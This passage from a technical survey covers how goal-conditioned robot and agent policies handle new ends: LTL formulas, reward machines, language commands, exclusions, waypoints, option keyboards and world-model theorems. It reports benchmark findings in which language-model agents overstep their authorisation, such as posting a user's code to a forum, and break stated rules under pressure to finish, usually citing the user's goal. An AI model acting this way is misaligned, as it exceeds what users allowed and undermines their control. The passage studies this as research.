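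One warehouse formula includes a path constraint that the robot must take a crate to region B without putting it down on the way. StructLTL succeeded in 95% of runs, DeepLTL in 67%, and a version of GenZ-LTL in 6%. That version lacked GenZ-LTL's usual method of simplifying the robot's sensor readings, which doesn't work in the warehouse.

Seeing only one step hurts a policy when an early choice rules out a later one. Jackermeier and colleagues changed the coloured zones so that entering a purple zone made all the green ones disappear. On three tasks that required planning around this, StructLTL succeeded in 92% to 94% of runs and the full GenZ-LTL in 49% to 65%. Each group's system did best overall in its own tests, so the choice of environment matters a good deal.

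When a task has no end, passing a finite test shows only that a policy hasn't broken the task's rule yet. If 3% of runs break the rule within the length of one test, and the risk stays constant, only about 5% of runs would go 100 times as long without breaking it.

### Reward machines, Boolean combinations and programs

A *reward machine* has states like an automaton, but each move between states, including staying put, has its own reward function. A reward machine for the office task could give a reward of 10 on delivery and subtract 1 for each step on the carpet. The difference from a formula matters most after a mistake. Once the robot steps on the carpet, the formula is false whatever the robot does next, so only the reward machine gives it a reason to leave quickly.

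A policy can also take a whole automaton as its goal input. RAD-embeddings, one of the methods Guo and colleagues tested, converts an automaton into a list of numbers. In the coloured zones, it succeeded 94% of the time on simpler formulas and 70% on complex ones. It accepts only automata for tasks that end.

Boolean task algebra, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues proposed in 2020, combines goals that a robot has already learned. For each goal, the robot learns a separate value for each possible destination. To get "reach B" from "reach A or B" and "reach B or C", it takes the lower of the two values for each destination, which leaves only B attractive. Taking the higher value gives "or", and a similar calculation gives "not". If the robot learned only one value per goal, taking the lower one could make B seem close when it isn't. For example, if A and C are each one step away and B is ten,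 both goals have high values.

If a policy has learned three goals that each split eight rooms in half in a different way, a user can combine them to pick out any room, and so can request any of the 256 sets of rooms without new training. These combinations apply only to where a run ends, so they can't express a path constraint or an order of visits unless the state records that history.

Abel and Ho also discuss 2025 work by Davidson and colleagues that treats goals as programs that produce rewards. A program can keep as many counts as it needs. For example, it could give a point whenever the office has received more parcels than the mail room. A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can't do this if the difference has no upper limit. But a policy can accept such programs as goal inputs only if it has learned in training to act on them.

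### Amounts and preferences

Subramani and colleagues prove that an LTL formula can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. Each policy produces a single run that either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so at least two of the three must tie.

A user therefore can't rank the delivery robot's three routes by noise. If a designer added a proposition "loud" for noise above a set limit, the user could send G ¬loud, but all routes below the limit would tie and the robot would take the fastest of them. Neither "a little quieter than last time" nor "use as little battery as possible" has a formula unless somebody turns it into a specific limit.

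LTL handles thresholds better than weights do. If the state records the running scores for speed and quiet, the designer can define the propositions speed3 and quiet3, each true when its score is at least 3. The formula F (office ∧ speed3 ∧ quiet3) then selects the back passage, which no weights on speed and quiet could select.

A formula can also express a deadline. With a destination input, the robot chose a corridor that was crowded half of the time, when it took 130 steps, over a back passage that always took 70. With a deadline of 100 steps, the formula ¬late U office is true in half of the corridor trips and in every trip through the back passage. A policy that maximises the probability of success takes the back passage, and so does one with a discount factor of 0.99.

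### New propositions

A user can combine existing propositions in new ways but can't add new ones. Before a user can ask the robot to avoid wet floors, a designer has to build a wet-floor detector and train the policy with the new proposition.

*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) loosens this limit with propositions that take parameters, such as a position or a colour. Without parameters, dividing each of three coordinates into 10 intervals creates 1,000 separate propositions. PlatoLTL uses one small network for each type of proposition to turn the parameters into part of the goal input, so the policy can handle positions that were not in its training. A user can name a new position but not a new type of property, because the designer has to define the types beforehand.

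In the hardest test, a simulated robot arm had to bring a particular cube to a given position and orientation. Random exploration almost never achieves this, and the success rate stayed near zero. Cloete and colleagues then added a training bonus for getting closer to the goal that doesn't change which policy is best, and the success rate rose to between 76% and 97%, depending on the task. The bonus had to reward grasping the cube before carrying it, because a simpler version led the gripper to a point between the cube and its destination.

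These systems also assume that the labelling function is correct. On a real robot it would usually be a detector that makes mistakes, and a "never" rule is sensitive to them. If a detector wrongly reports carpet on one step in a thousand, the automaton enters "failed" on about 18% of 200-step trips, even if the robot never touches the carpet. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) describes a way to learn the detectors from raw observations together with the policy. This worked almost as well as using the correct labels, but the paper leaves noisy observations, and propositions about anything other than the robot's location, to future work.

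## Natural-language commands

A formula can use only the propositions that a designer has defined, whereas an English command can express a kind of request that nobody foresaw. All six of the delivery robot's requests are ordinary sentences, including "use as little battery as possible" and "take a route that scores at least 3 on both counts".

English speakers understand a natural-language command, but a policy receives a list of numbers computed from the sentence, and training determines how the policy acts on them. A formula gets its meaning from an automaton and a labelling function, which a designer can inspect. A sentence has no such definition, so its effect on the policy comes only from training.

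### From a sentence to a goal input

An *encoder* turns a sentence into numbers. *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compared three encoders in a 3D game in which an agent receives commands such as "Go to the green torch". The first is a network that processes one word at a time and updates a list of 256 numbers. The second had already learned from general English text, and its weights stayed fixed. The third ignores the words and represents each command as a *one-hot* goal, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position assigned to that command.

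Chan and colleagues used hindsight relabelling to connect the numbers with behaviour. After each run, a program described in words what the agent had achieved. If the agent was told to go to the armor but ended up at the blue torch, they stored the run again as a success at "Go to blue torch".

With each of the three encoders, the agent succeeded on 80% of single-target commands. On commands that joined two targets with "and", it succeeded 97% of the time with the first encoder, 88% with the second and 24% with one-hot goals. One-hot goals can express these commands too, since each command has its own position. But 20 targets make 190 pairs, and a one-hot learner has to learn each pair separately, while a learner given sentences can apply what it learned about a word in one pair to other pairs. With the first encoder, the agent also completed 83% of combined commands that it had never trained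 on, for which a one-hot list has no position. With the second, it succeeded on 66% of single-target commands in which a synonym it had not seen replaced one of the words. These results come from only two training runs per method.

Without descriptions, the agent succeeded on at most about 12% of the combined commands. The content of the descriptions also matters. Unlike a target state, a description can record the route, as in "reached the office without touching the carpet", but only if the program that writes it checks whether the agent touched the carpet.

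Training can also tie a sentence to a reward. Röder, Eppe and Wermter (2022), in *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, give a simulated robot arm the reward

$$R(s', z) = 0 \text{ if } C(s', z) \text{ holds, and } -1 \text{ otherwise},$$

where z is the sentence and C is a condition that many states can meet. For "reach the green cube", the condition is that the arm lightly touches the green cube. Their commands use the verbs "reach", "touch" and "contact" with the same condition, so the policy has no reason to treat them differently. A user who says "reach for the cube but don't touch it" would be relying on a distinction that training never made.

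The same scheme covers language models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, treat a language model as a goal-conditioned policy. The instruction is the goal, the text so far is the state and the next piece of text is the action. When an answer is unsatisfactory, they replace its instruction with one that the answer satisfies. For example, an answer that scores better than 75% of the training answers could be paired with an instruction to produce an answer of that rank, which is a return target expressed in words.

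Most vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a sentence as input, learn by imitating recordings labelled with sentences. A word therefore means whatever people did in the recordings labelled with it. Suppose every recording labelled "quietly" shows the delivery robot taking the long way. A policy that takes the long way whenever it receives "quietly" fits this data perfectly, and it will still do so in a building where the long way is noisier.

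### What a sentence leaves open

"Set the table" specifies neither where things go nor how to put them there. If a plate, a fork, a knife and a glass can each go in any of 10 spots, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible layouts and 24 orders for placing the items. A person would rule out most layouts by convention and choose among the rest by looking at the other place settings. A robot uses the default it learned in training, which comes from the homes or laboratories where people recorded its training data.

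Leaving details out of a command is often useful, as the over-specified goal images showed. But the user can't tell from the command which missing details the robot will fill in badly.

The user can add more words, such as "with the forks on the right", but these help only if the policy has learned in training what they mean. According to *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026), the language in robot training data is much narrower and more repetitive than the language people use. The paper reduces the training instructions to recurring templates with slots for an action, an object and a destination. Such a template has no slot for "quietly", "off the carpet" or "without using much battery".

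When an instruction specifies nothing, the policy follows its default behavior. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot policy that had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Given "xxx" as its instruction, the policy still reached for the dressing. Jang and colleagues found something similar with empty instructions.

Requests to language-model agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and a file system, also leave limits unstated. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from documented cases of agents doing more than their users had authorised. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. One agent also posted the user's code there, from the user's account. Across four recent models, agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, although they could always finish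 the task without doing so. More reasoning effort made no overall difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not ask. This is only a correlation, but asking is the obvious remedy when a request leaves something open.

### New words for an old task

A policy that follows language should do the same thing when a user rephrases a familiar command. The evidence on whether policies do this looks contradictory. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, report that the robot policy π0.5 turned on a simulated stove every time when told to "switch on the stove" but 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also reports steep drops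 in success after rewording. But Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found that changes in wording barely affect policies, because policies tend to ignore the instruction completely.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instructions from the simulated LIBERO tasks. π0.5 still succeeded 57% to 72% of the time in three of LIBERO's four parts, where the scene gives clues to the task. It succeeded 10% of the time in the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, where the scene is the same for every task and only the instruction differs. The steep drops in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding* come from LIBERO-Goal, where a policy needs the instruction to identify the task.

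Robustness to rewording can therefore be a bad sign. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) changed instructions in five ways and traced the effects inside two policies. Both reacted strongly to changed direction words and to empty instructions. They reacted comparatively little to rephrasing, which is desirable, but they also reacted comparatively little when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, which should make a difference.

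### New targets in a familiar scene

The easiest change of goal for a target-state policy is a new destination or object. To test this kind of change with language commands, Fang and colleagues kept the LIBERO scenes and wrote 50 new commands that the robot could carry out in them. Some named objects that had only been in the background during training, and others named objects that did not appear in the policy's LIBERO training.

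π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials, and in 60.9% it carried out the task it had learned for that scene. An older policy, OpenVLA-OFT, managed 0.4% and 78.6%. Lack of skill explains some of these failures, since the new objects may be harder to grip, but it can't explain all of them. When Fang and colleagues removed the object that the policies had learned to pick up from one group of scenes, average success on the same commands doubled from 20% to 40%.

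Their remedy is to strengthen the influence of the sentence. At each step, the system computes one action with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose the familiar object is on the right and the requested one is on the left. The arm would move 10 cm to the right without the words and 4 cm with them. With ω = 2, it moves 10 + 2 × (4 − 10) = −2, or 2 cm to the left. This method raised π0.5's success rate to 16.8%, and to 21.7% when a separately trained policy without language supplied the first term. The words therefore carried some information about the new target, but most attempts still failed.

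*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) explains that if training pairs each instruction with only one movement, a policy can retrieve the movement from the sentence and fail when the scene requires a different one. The training data therefore needs to include both different commands in the same scene and the same command in scenes that call for different movements.

### Prohibitions for robots

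Researchers worked on constraints in plain text before robot policies of this kind existed. In 2021, Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues trained agents in a grid world with written constraints of three types: a limit on how often the agent may enter a kind of cell, a minimum distance from something, and a ban that starts after some event. One network learned to turn the text into a map of forbidden cells and a number of allowed violations, and a second network used these to choose actions. The system could follow a new sentence about cells, but not one like "move quietly", which can't be expressed as a map of cells.

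Current robot policies get no such map. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three policies that had been trained on positive commands. They gave the policies commands for the same skills but with an exclusion, such as "Give me a tool, except the knife". A trial succeeded only if the robot completed the task and respected the exclusion.

| Policy | Positive commands | Exclusions | Exclusions, after training on recordings of them |
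|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 71.1% | 1.1% | 68.9% |
| π0 | 68.2% | 15.4% | 71.3% |
| π0.5 | 92.8% | 2.6% | 88.6% |

This failure is more purely about language than the one with new targets, because π0.5 clearly had the skills. Picking an object at random would probably do better than 2.6%. The word "knife" seems to draw the arm towards the knife, while "except" has no effect.

Li and colleagues then found a way to teach exclusions without recording new movements. For each exclusion, they listed the positive commands that would satisfy it, so "Place any food except the chips on the plate" was matched with the commands for the hamburger and the fries. They added a few small layers to the policy and trained them so that an exclusion changes the policy's internal representation of the scene in the same way as one of the permitted commands. With these layers, π0.5 reached 88.5% success on exclusions.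 On a physical robot arm, success on exclusions rose from 12.4% to 88.8%, while success on positive commands barely changed.

The method works because these exclusions are choices among known commands. Li and colleagues adapted the policies to a chosen set of exclusions, so their figures don't measure how a policy would handle a different kind. None of their exclusions concerns the path. To teach "stay off the carpet" this way, a designer would need positive commands for routes that avoid the carpet, which the delivery robot with only a destination input never learned.

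The success rates for new targets (13.2%) and exclusions (2.6%) come from different tasks and differently trained copies of π0.5, so the gap between them means little. Both are far below the 96.9% that Fang and colleagues measured on familiar commands.

Neither set of tests includes a preference, such as "quiet matters more than speed", or an unfamiliar objective, such as saving battery. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* found that corrections on how to carry out a task did not make robots more successful, which hints that preferences may also be hard to follow. An unfamiliar objective should be harder still. A policy could learn to save battery on command only if the recordings differed in battery use and their labels mentioned it. Otherwise "save battery" would have no more connection to the robot's movements than "xxx".

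### Language models that receive a ban and a task

Language models are trained on far more text than robot policies are, and they follow simple bans much better. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models had to describe a word without using any word on a forbidden list, as in the game Taboo. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, avoided the forbidden words 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.0% when the prompt left out the ban. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, avoided them 97.4% of the time when it could reason first.

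Compliance depends on how strongly the model's training favors a different response. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested bans on specific words, such as asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when it would otherwise have used the word less than 20% of the time, and in 44% when it would otherwise have used it at least 80% of the time. The ban therefore works worst when the user most needs it. Bans can also wear off. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found that some models increasingly broke formatting bans as a session grew longer, while still meeting the requirements given alongside them.

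Agents face a harder test when they can't both finish the task and obey a ban. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office scenarios of this kind. In one, the agent has to send out payments, but the finance procedure requires two signatures and one payment has only one. The people who could approve it are away, so the agent can comply only by leaving that payment unsent.

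In one version of each scenario, the user stated the rule together with the task. In another, the rule was in an internal document that the task pointed to. Lee and colleagues also ran each version with "persistence", meaning instructions to keep going until the task was complete and up to six reminders when the agent stopped. Averaged over 12 models, the agents broke the rule in the following share of runs:

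| Where the rule was | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents thus obeyed a prohibition from the user more than nine times out of ten, even though obeying meant failing the task. Some runs counted as compliant only because gpt-oss-20b often did not attempt the task. The models also differed widely. With persistence and the rule in a document, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

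Few of the violations happened because the agent missed the rule. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. It usually cited the user's goal as its reason for going ahead.

So the agents could restate the rule but still gave it less weight than the task. A user who writes "see this through to the end" changes that weight, probably without meaning to. Half of the violations that appeared only with persistence happened before any reminder, when the agent had received only the opening instructions. With a weight vector, the user would at least have seen the trade-off as a number.

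These rates overstate what happens in ordinary work, where following a rule rarely makes a task impossible. All 12 models have openly available weights, but closed models overstep too. In the authorisation tests by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did more than the user had authorised in 13.5% to 18.9% of runs, depending on the software that ran it. Those tests did not measure whether models obeyed a stated ban.

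### Does language remove the format limit?

The argument that natural-language commands let a policy follow new ends is that words can be combined in new ways. Chan and colleagues' agent followed most of the combined commands it had never trained on, and a language model can apply a ban that somebody has just made up. No list of regions or weights allows that much freedom. On this view, the failures of robot policies come from small, repetitive datasets and should become less common as the data improve.

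The opposing view is that language only moves the limit into the training data, which determine what the words mean to the policy. The robot results fit this view better. "Hot plate" and "except" are plain English, but meant little or the wrong thing to policies trained on recordings that didn't include them. More varied recordings will give meaning to more words, but a designer still has to decide which differences in behaviour the labels describe.

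Where the limit lies still matters in practice. A robot that accepts only coordinates needs a new input and a new policy before a user can mention the carpet. If it accepts sentences, the designer can keep the same input and train the policy further. Li and colleagues taught π0.5 its exclusions in 4.6 hours by training 11.6 million of its 3.7 billion parameters, whereas training on new recordings took about 180 hours. Better vocabulary would help language-model agents less, because they broke rules they had just restated.

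Sentence input also makes the limit harder for the user to notice. Somebody who can enter only coordinates knows that the robot can't receive a request about the carpet. A robot that accepts sentences will accept the request but may still drive down the corridor. Jang and colleagues tried a check that could help. Before moving, the robot compares its first planned movements with those for an empty instruction, and stays still if the two are nearly the same. A designer could test a single phrase in the same way, by comparing the plans with and without "stay off the carpet". If they match, the phrase had no effect and the robot can warn the user. The check would not catch the knife example, though, because there the added words do change the plan, but in the wrong direction.

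## Putting a new end into a format the policy accepts

A robot's users may be unable to retrain it because they lack the data and computing power or because the manufacturer doesn't release the weights. They can still choose its input. A program can translate a request into the format the robot accepts and change the input while the robot is moving.

### From a sentence to a picture

Suppose a robot arm's policy accepts only goal images, and a user types "put the orange crayon in the drawer". *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (Black, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2023) presents SuSIE, which turns such a sentence into pictures. Its image editor is InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits photographs according to written instructions, trained further on captioned videos of people and robots. Given a video frame and the caption, the editor learned to generate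 a frame from slightly later in the same video. A separate policy, which receives no words, learned from robot recordings how to reach such frames. In use, the editor draws a picture of the near future, the policy heads for it for a fixed number of steps, and the editor draws the next picture from the arm's new position.

The editor interprets the words using what it learned from internet images and captions, so the policy only has to control the arm. Training can therefore include human videos, which contain no robot actions, and the policy can learn from robot recordings without captions. Black and colleagues report that, on a physical arm, their method handled unfamiliar objects and scenes better than RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter model that takes sentences directly and had trained on about ten times as much robot data. They found that other policies often interpreted a command correctly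 but placed the gripper inaccurately.

GRIF, another method from 2023, turns a sentence into a goal without first making a picture. It trains one encoder for sentences and another for pairs of images that show a scene before and after a task, so that a sentence and the pair it describes get nearly the same list of numbers. The policy takes this list as its goal. GRIF uses pairs because an instruction such as "move the cup to the left" describes a change, which a picture of the final scene alone doesn't show.

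### What a translation loses

The delivery robot's user now says "go to the office, but stay off the carpet", and a translator turns this into a photograph of the robot at the office door. The translator produces the same photograph for "go to the office", so the policy receives the same input for both requests and takes the carpeted corridor both times. A better image model wouldn't help, because the photograph correctly shows how both trips end. GRIF has the same problem, since the two trips have the same "before" and "after" images.

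SuSIE's pictures show moments along the way, so they can convey more of the request. A picture of the robot at the entrance to the back passage, for example, would convey part of it. Whether the editor draws that picture depends on its own training. If no caption in its training videos mentioned carpets, it will probably draw the corridor, because that is what usually comes next on a trip to the office. The editor then has the same trained default as the policy.

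For a policy that takes a task vector, a language model can first write the request as a short program that gives each state a reward, here −1 on the carpet and 0 elsewhere. A second program then turns this reward into a vector, as in the forward-backward method. The reward program expresses the carpet request correctly, which the user can check by reading it, but the vector may not, because projecting the reward onto too few features can spread the penalty over the whole hall. The reward program can't express "Get a signature first" unless the state records the signature.

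A translation may also have to add information. For a policy that takes weights, "quiet matters more than speed" has to become a pair of numbers, and the sentence doesn't determine which pair. If the back passage scored (6, 6), a weight of 0.55 on quiet would select it, while 0.7 would select the long way. Both weights fit the sentence, so the translator's choice of weight determines the route.

As with sentence commands, a user can detect a lost clause before the robot moves by comparing the images generated with and without it. An image generator draws a slightly different picture each time, so the user would have to compare several.

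### Waypoints

A robot that accepts only destinations can still use the back passage if a program first gives it a point inside the passage as its destination, then gives it "office" once it arrives. No single target state can specify this route. The program keeps track of which waypoint comes next, so the robot's behaviour can depend on what happened earlier even though each input is an ordinary destination. The same method works for "reception first, then the office".

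Suppose the corridor takes 50 steps from the junction to the office and the back passage takes 70. A waypoint in the back passage then produces the intended route only if it is between 10 and 60 steps in. If it is 5 steps in, the robot gets there, receives "office", and turns round to cross the carpet, because going on would take 65 steps and returning to use the corridor takes 55. If it is 65 steps in, the robot crosses the carpet on the way to the waypoint, because the quickest way there is down the corridor and in from the office end, which also takes 55 steps. A waypoint within the range works because the robot prefers short routes, the same default that led it onto the carpet before.

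A sequence of waypoints guarantees a path constraint if no route from one waypoint to the next can break it, for example because a locked door closes off the corridor. If some route can break it, the guarantee depends on how the policy behaves between waypoints. Suppose the policy always reaches the next waypoint within $d$ steps. Every place it passes is then within $d/2$ steps of the previous waypoint or the next one. The robot therefore can't touch the carpet if every trip between a waypoint and the carpet, in either direction, takes more than $d/2$ steps.

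With waypoints up to 10 steps apart, each has to be at least 6 steps from the carpet. Where the only path over bare floor stays 2 steps from the carpet, the waypoints can be at most 3 steps apart, so the program specifies nearly every move. The guarantee also fails if the robot gets stuck and takes more than $d$ steps.

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot can break a constraint on its way to a safe subgoal, for instance by accelerating too much. They also found that choosing safe subgoals was not enough, because the upper-level policy learned to pick ones behind obstacles and the lower-level policy then had to find a long way round. Their system, ITES, therefore trains both levels to keep the safety cost low. The lower level also trains in a learned model of the environment that predicts the results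 of its moves. They report that ITES stayed within its cost limit on long navigation and manipulation tasks. But because both levels learned from one particular cost, a new constraint would require retraining them.

### Weights that change with the state

The option keyboard, a method from 2019, does for successor-feature weights what waypoints do for destinations. It replaces the fixed weight vector in generalised policy improvement with weights $\omega(s)$ that depend on the state:

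$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s, a) \cdot \omega(s)$$

For example, suppose a trip has two stretches, and on each the robot can go fast, scoring (5, 0) in speed and quiet, or go quietly, scoring (0, 5). Unless the weights are equal, keeping them fixed leads to the same choice on both stretches and a total of (10, 0) or (0, 10). A program that puts all the weight on speed during the first stretch and on quiet during the second gets (5, 5) on every trip. This satisfies the request for at least 3 on both, which the coin flip between two routes met only on average.

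The keyboard can't do this when there is only one choice to make, as at the junction with the corridor (10, 0), the long way (0, 10) and the back passage (4, 4). The keyboard allows negative weights, and (−1, −1) would select the back passage because its total is the lowest. But this stops working if the robot can also stay where it is, for a score of (0, 0). Whatever the weights, the back passage's score is then 0.4 times the corridor's plus 0.4 times the long way's plus 0.2 times zero, and an average of three scores can't be higher than all three. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) proves the same limit with a choice among four actions.

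Their main result limits how many policies the keyboard needs. Without the keyboard, finding the best policy for every fixed weighting requires a convex coverage set, a set of policies that often grows exponentially with the number of features. Alegre and colleagues start from a single policy and train a *meta-policy*, a network that chooses the weights in each state. They then look for weightings under which some action would earn more than anything the keyboard can produce, train a new policy for one of them, and repeat until none remain. If every training step finds the optimum, the resulting keyboard is optimal for all weightings and never needs more policies than the convex coverage set contains. In the Minecart game, two or three policies were nearly enough.

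The same policies also cover a task that no fixed weights can express if, in every state, the best action for the task is also the best action for some weighting. Alegre and colleagues tested such a task in a grid with two kinds of item, where the agent had to collect all items of one kind before any of the other. The keyboard solved it, while a standard algorithm that learned from scratch did not. Keeping the known policies unchanged reduced the training needed for the new end, but the meta-policy still had to train on the new task.

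### A planner above the policy

A person can choose the waypoints or weights for one trip. If a program chooses them by comparing predicted outcomes, the robot has a planner again, which brings back the search that distillation removed. The search now takes less computation because the planner doesn't have to run at every step. At the speeds of He and colleagues' cube-turning system, running the planner once for every 20 decisions its distilled copy makes would raise the average time per decision only from about 22 to 28.5 milliseconds.

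Changing the input along the way also greatly increases what the policy can do. In the world with 10 states and 4 actions, a policy given one fixed target state can produce at most 10 of the roughly one million deterministic policies. If a planner can send a new target at every step, and every move is the quickest way to some target, the system can produce all of them.

*Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Parimi and Williams, 2025) presents such a planner for simulated robots. A goal-conditioned policy first learns to reach targets, and two value functions learn to predict how many steps each trip takes and how much cost it incurs, for example by passing too close to furniture. The planner then builds a graph from states the robot visited in training. It connects two states if the predicted distance and cost between them are below set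 limits, searches the graph for a route, and gives the policy the states on that route one by one. With several robots, it also prevents any two from being in the same place at the same time.

| Task in a simulated 2D space | Policy alone | Planner that ignores cost | Planner that limits cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot, easy | 0.46 | 1.38 | 0.49 |
| One robot, medium | 1.58 | 2.30 | 1.59 |
| One robot, hard | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.09 |
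| Twenty robots, hard | not tested | 11.96 | 8.36 |

The figures are average costs per trip, and the robots reached their goals in at least 98% of trials. For a single robot, planning with costs helped only on the hard problems, and the difference there was small compared with the spread between trials, which was about 4. Planning without costs made the easy and medium trips worse than no planning. The results in the last column also come from a policy that had received further training to avoid costs, so the improvement there is not due to the planner alone.

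The cost limit doesn't guarantee that a route avoids carpet, because it applies to a predicted average. If a connection crosses 5 steps of carpet in 10% of trips and none in the rest, its average cost is 0.5, so a limit of 1 keeps it in the graph. The limit also applies to each connection separately, so a route with ten connections at 0.9 each would pass.

After training, a user can lower the limit or delete places from the graph without changing the policy. The new end is then in the planner, and the policy still takes the quickest way to whatever target it receives. If the planner crashes and a backup program sends "office" directly, the robot goes down the carpeted corridor again. An engineer who wants to know why the robot avoids the carpet has to look at the planner, because the policy has not changed. The programs that coding agents write for Tessler and colleagues' humanoid also keep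 the new end outside the policy.

A planner can handle most of the delivery robot's requests in this way, as long as it can predict the relevant quantity for each part of a route. If it can estimate battery use between each pair of waypoints, it can search for the route that uses the least. It can also select the back passage, because that is the only route with at least 3 on both counts. But the planner can only combine behaviour the policy already has. If the robot is noisy because it drives fast, and the policy always drives at full speed, no sequence of destinations will make it quiet.

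SuSIE also has a component that chooses the policy's inputs, but this image editor generates one next picture and doesn't compare alternatives. Black and colleagues generated single pictures because systems that generate a whole video of the task have to get every frame physically right. In their tests, open-source video models often produced inconsistent frames, which confused the policy.

### What a policy must know to follow many ends

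A planner needs predictions, which are hard to learn in a complicated environment. Training a policy to follow a very broad format directly doesn't avoid this problem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if a policy follows a wide enough range of goals well enough, its choices reveal how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Such a set of transition probabilities is a *world model*.

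The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities don't change over time, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the policy sees the full state and is deterministic. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as "eventually reach the junction, then be in the corridor at the next step", or several such sequences joined by "or", where $n$ is called the *depth*. For every goal up to this depth, the policy's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

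The proof extracts the probabilities by asking the policy to choose between two bets. Suppose the robot skids on 30% of its trips through a shortcut, and an experimenter wants to find this out from its behaviour alone. The goal is to turn left and then take the shortcut ten times with at most $r$ skids, or to turn right and then take it ten times with more than $r$ skids. For $r = 2$, the first bet succeeds with a probability of 38% and the second with 62%, so a good policy turns right. For $r = 3$, the first bet has a 65% chance, and the policy turns left. The switch at 3 indicates a skid rate of about 3 in 10. In general, the estimate $\hat P$ of a transition probability $P$ has an error of at most

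$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the 30% skid rate, a policy that succeeds half as often as the best one on goals up to depth 101 gives an estimate within about 9 percentage points of the true value. At depth 10,001, the error is at most about 1 point. The proof uses only $n$ either-or goals, so the policy doesn't need to do well on every goal. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The estimates were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives.

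The theorem doesn't apply to agents that only look one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that we can infer nothing certain about the probabilities from even an optimal policy for goals of the form "be in one of these states at the next step". Such a policy only has to pick the action most likely to work. If one action works 90% of the time and another 20%, it would pick the same action if the figures were 30% and 10%.

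A robot that accepts only destinations falls between these two results. Its goals have a depth of 1, for which the bound is uninformative, but they can be many steps away. If the robot isn't rewarded for speed, it can eventually reach any destination by choosing moves that sometimes bring it closer, without knowing how often they fail.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to policies that randomize and don't see the full state, if $\delta$ is below 0.5. It also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for deterministic policies. The extension requires goals that refer to the true states. If they refer only to what the policy observes, the result can fail, because a policy that always sees the same thing can be optimal without encoding anything about the underlying world.

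The theorem doesn't establish how often real agents meet its condition. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that a suboptimal policy that chooses from the current state alone can't keep any fixed failure rate for goals of unlimited depth. Small errors compound, so a policy that is 99% as good as the best one at each of 100 independent subgoals is only 37% as good at completing all of them. Lu and colleagues therefore test the policy's knowledge one transition at a time. For a nearly perfect policy and goals with 20 repetitions, their bound on the error is about 2.4 percentage points. Their test needs the true probability for comparison, so it can show which parts of a known environment a policy has learned, but it can't map an unknown one.

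These results are about competence, so a broad format alone doesn't imply a world model. A policy that accepts every English sentence but follows few of them may contain little information about its environment. Richens and colleagues also point out that their theorem shows only that someone could recover a model from the policy's choices, not that the policy uses one to plan.

The recovered model could still be useful to a planner that lacks one. Richens and colleagues suggest applying their method to policies that follow LTL formulas, such as Vaezipoor and colleagues' policy, and using the recovered models to debug those policies. A planner could also use these models to find how often the robot skids in the shortcut, if the policy's input format lets an experimenter pose the bets.
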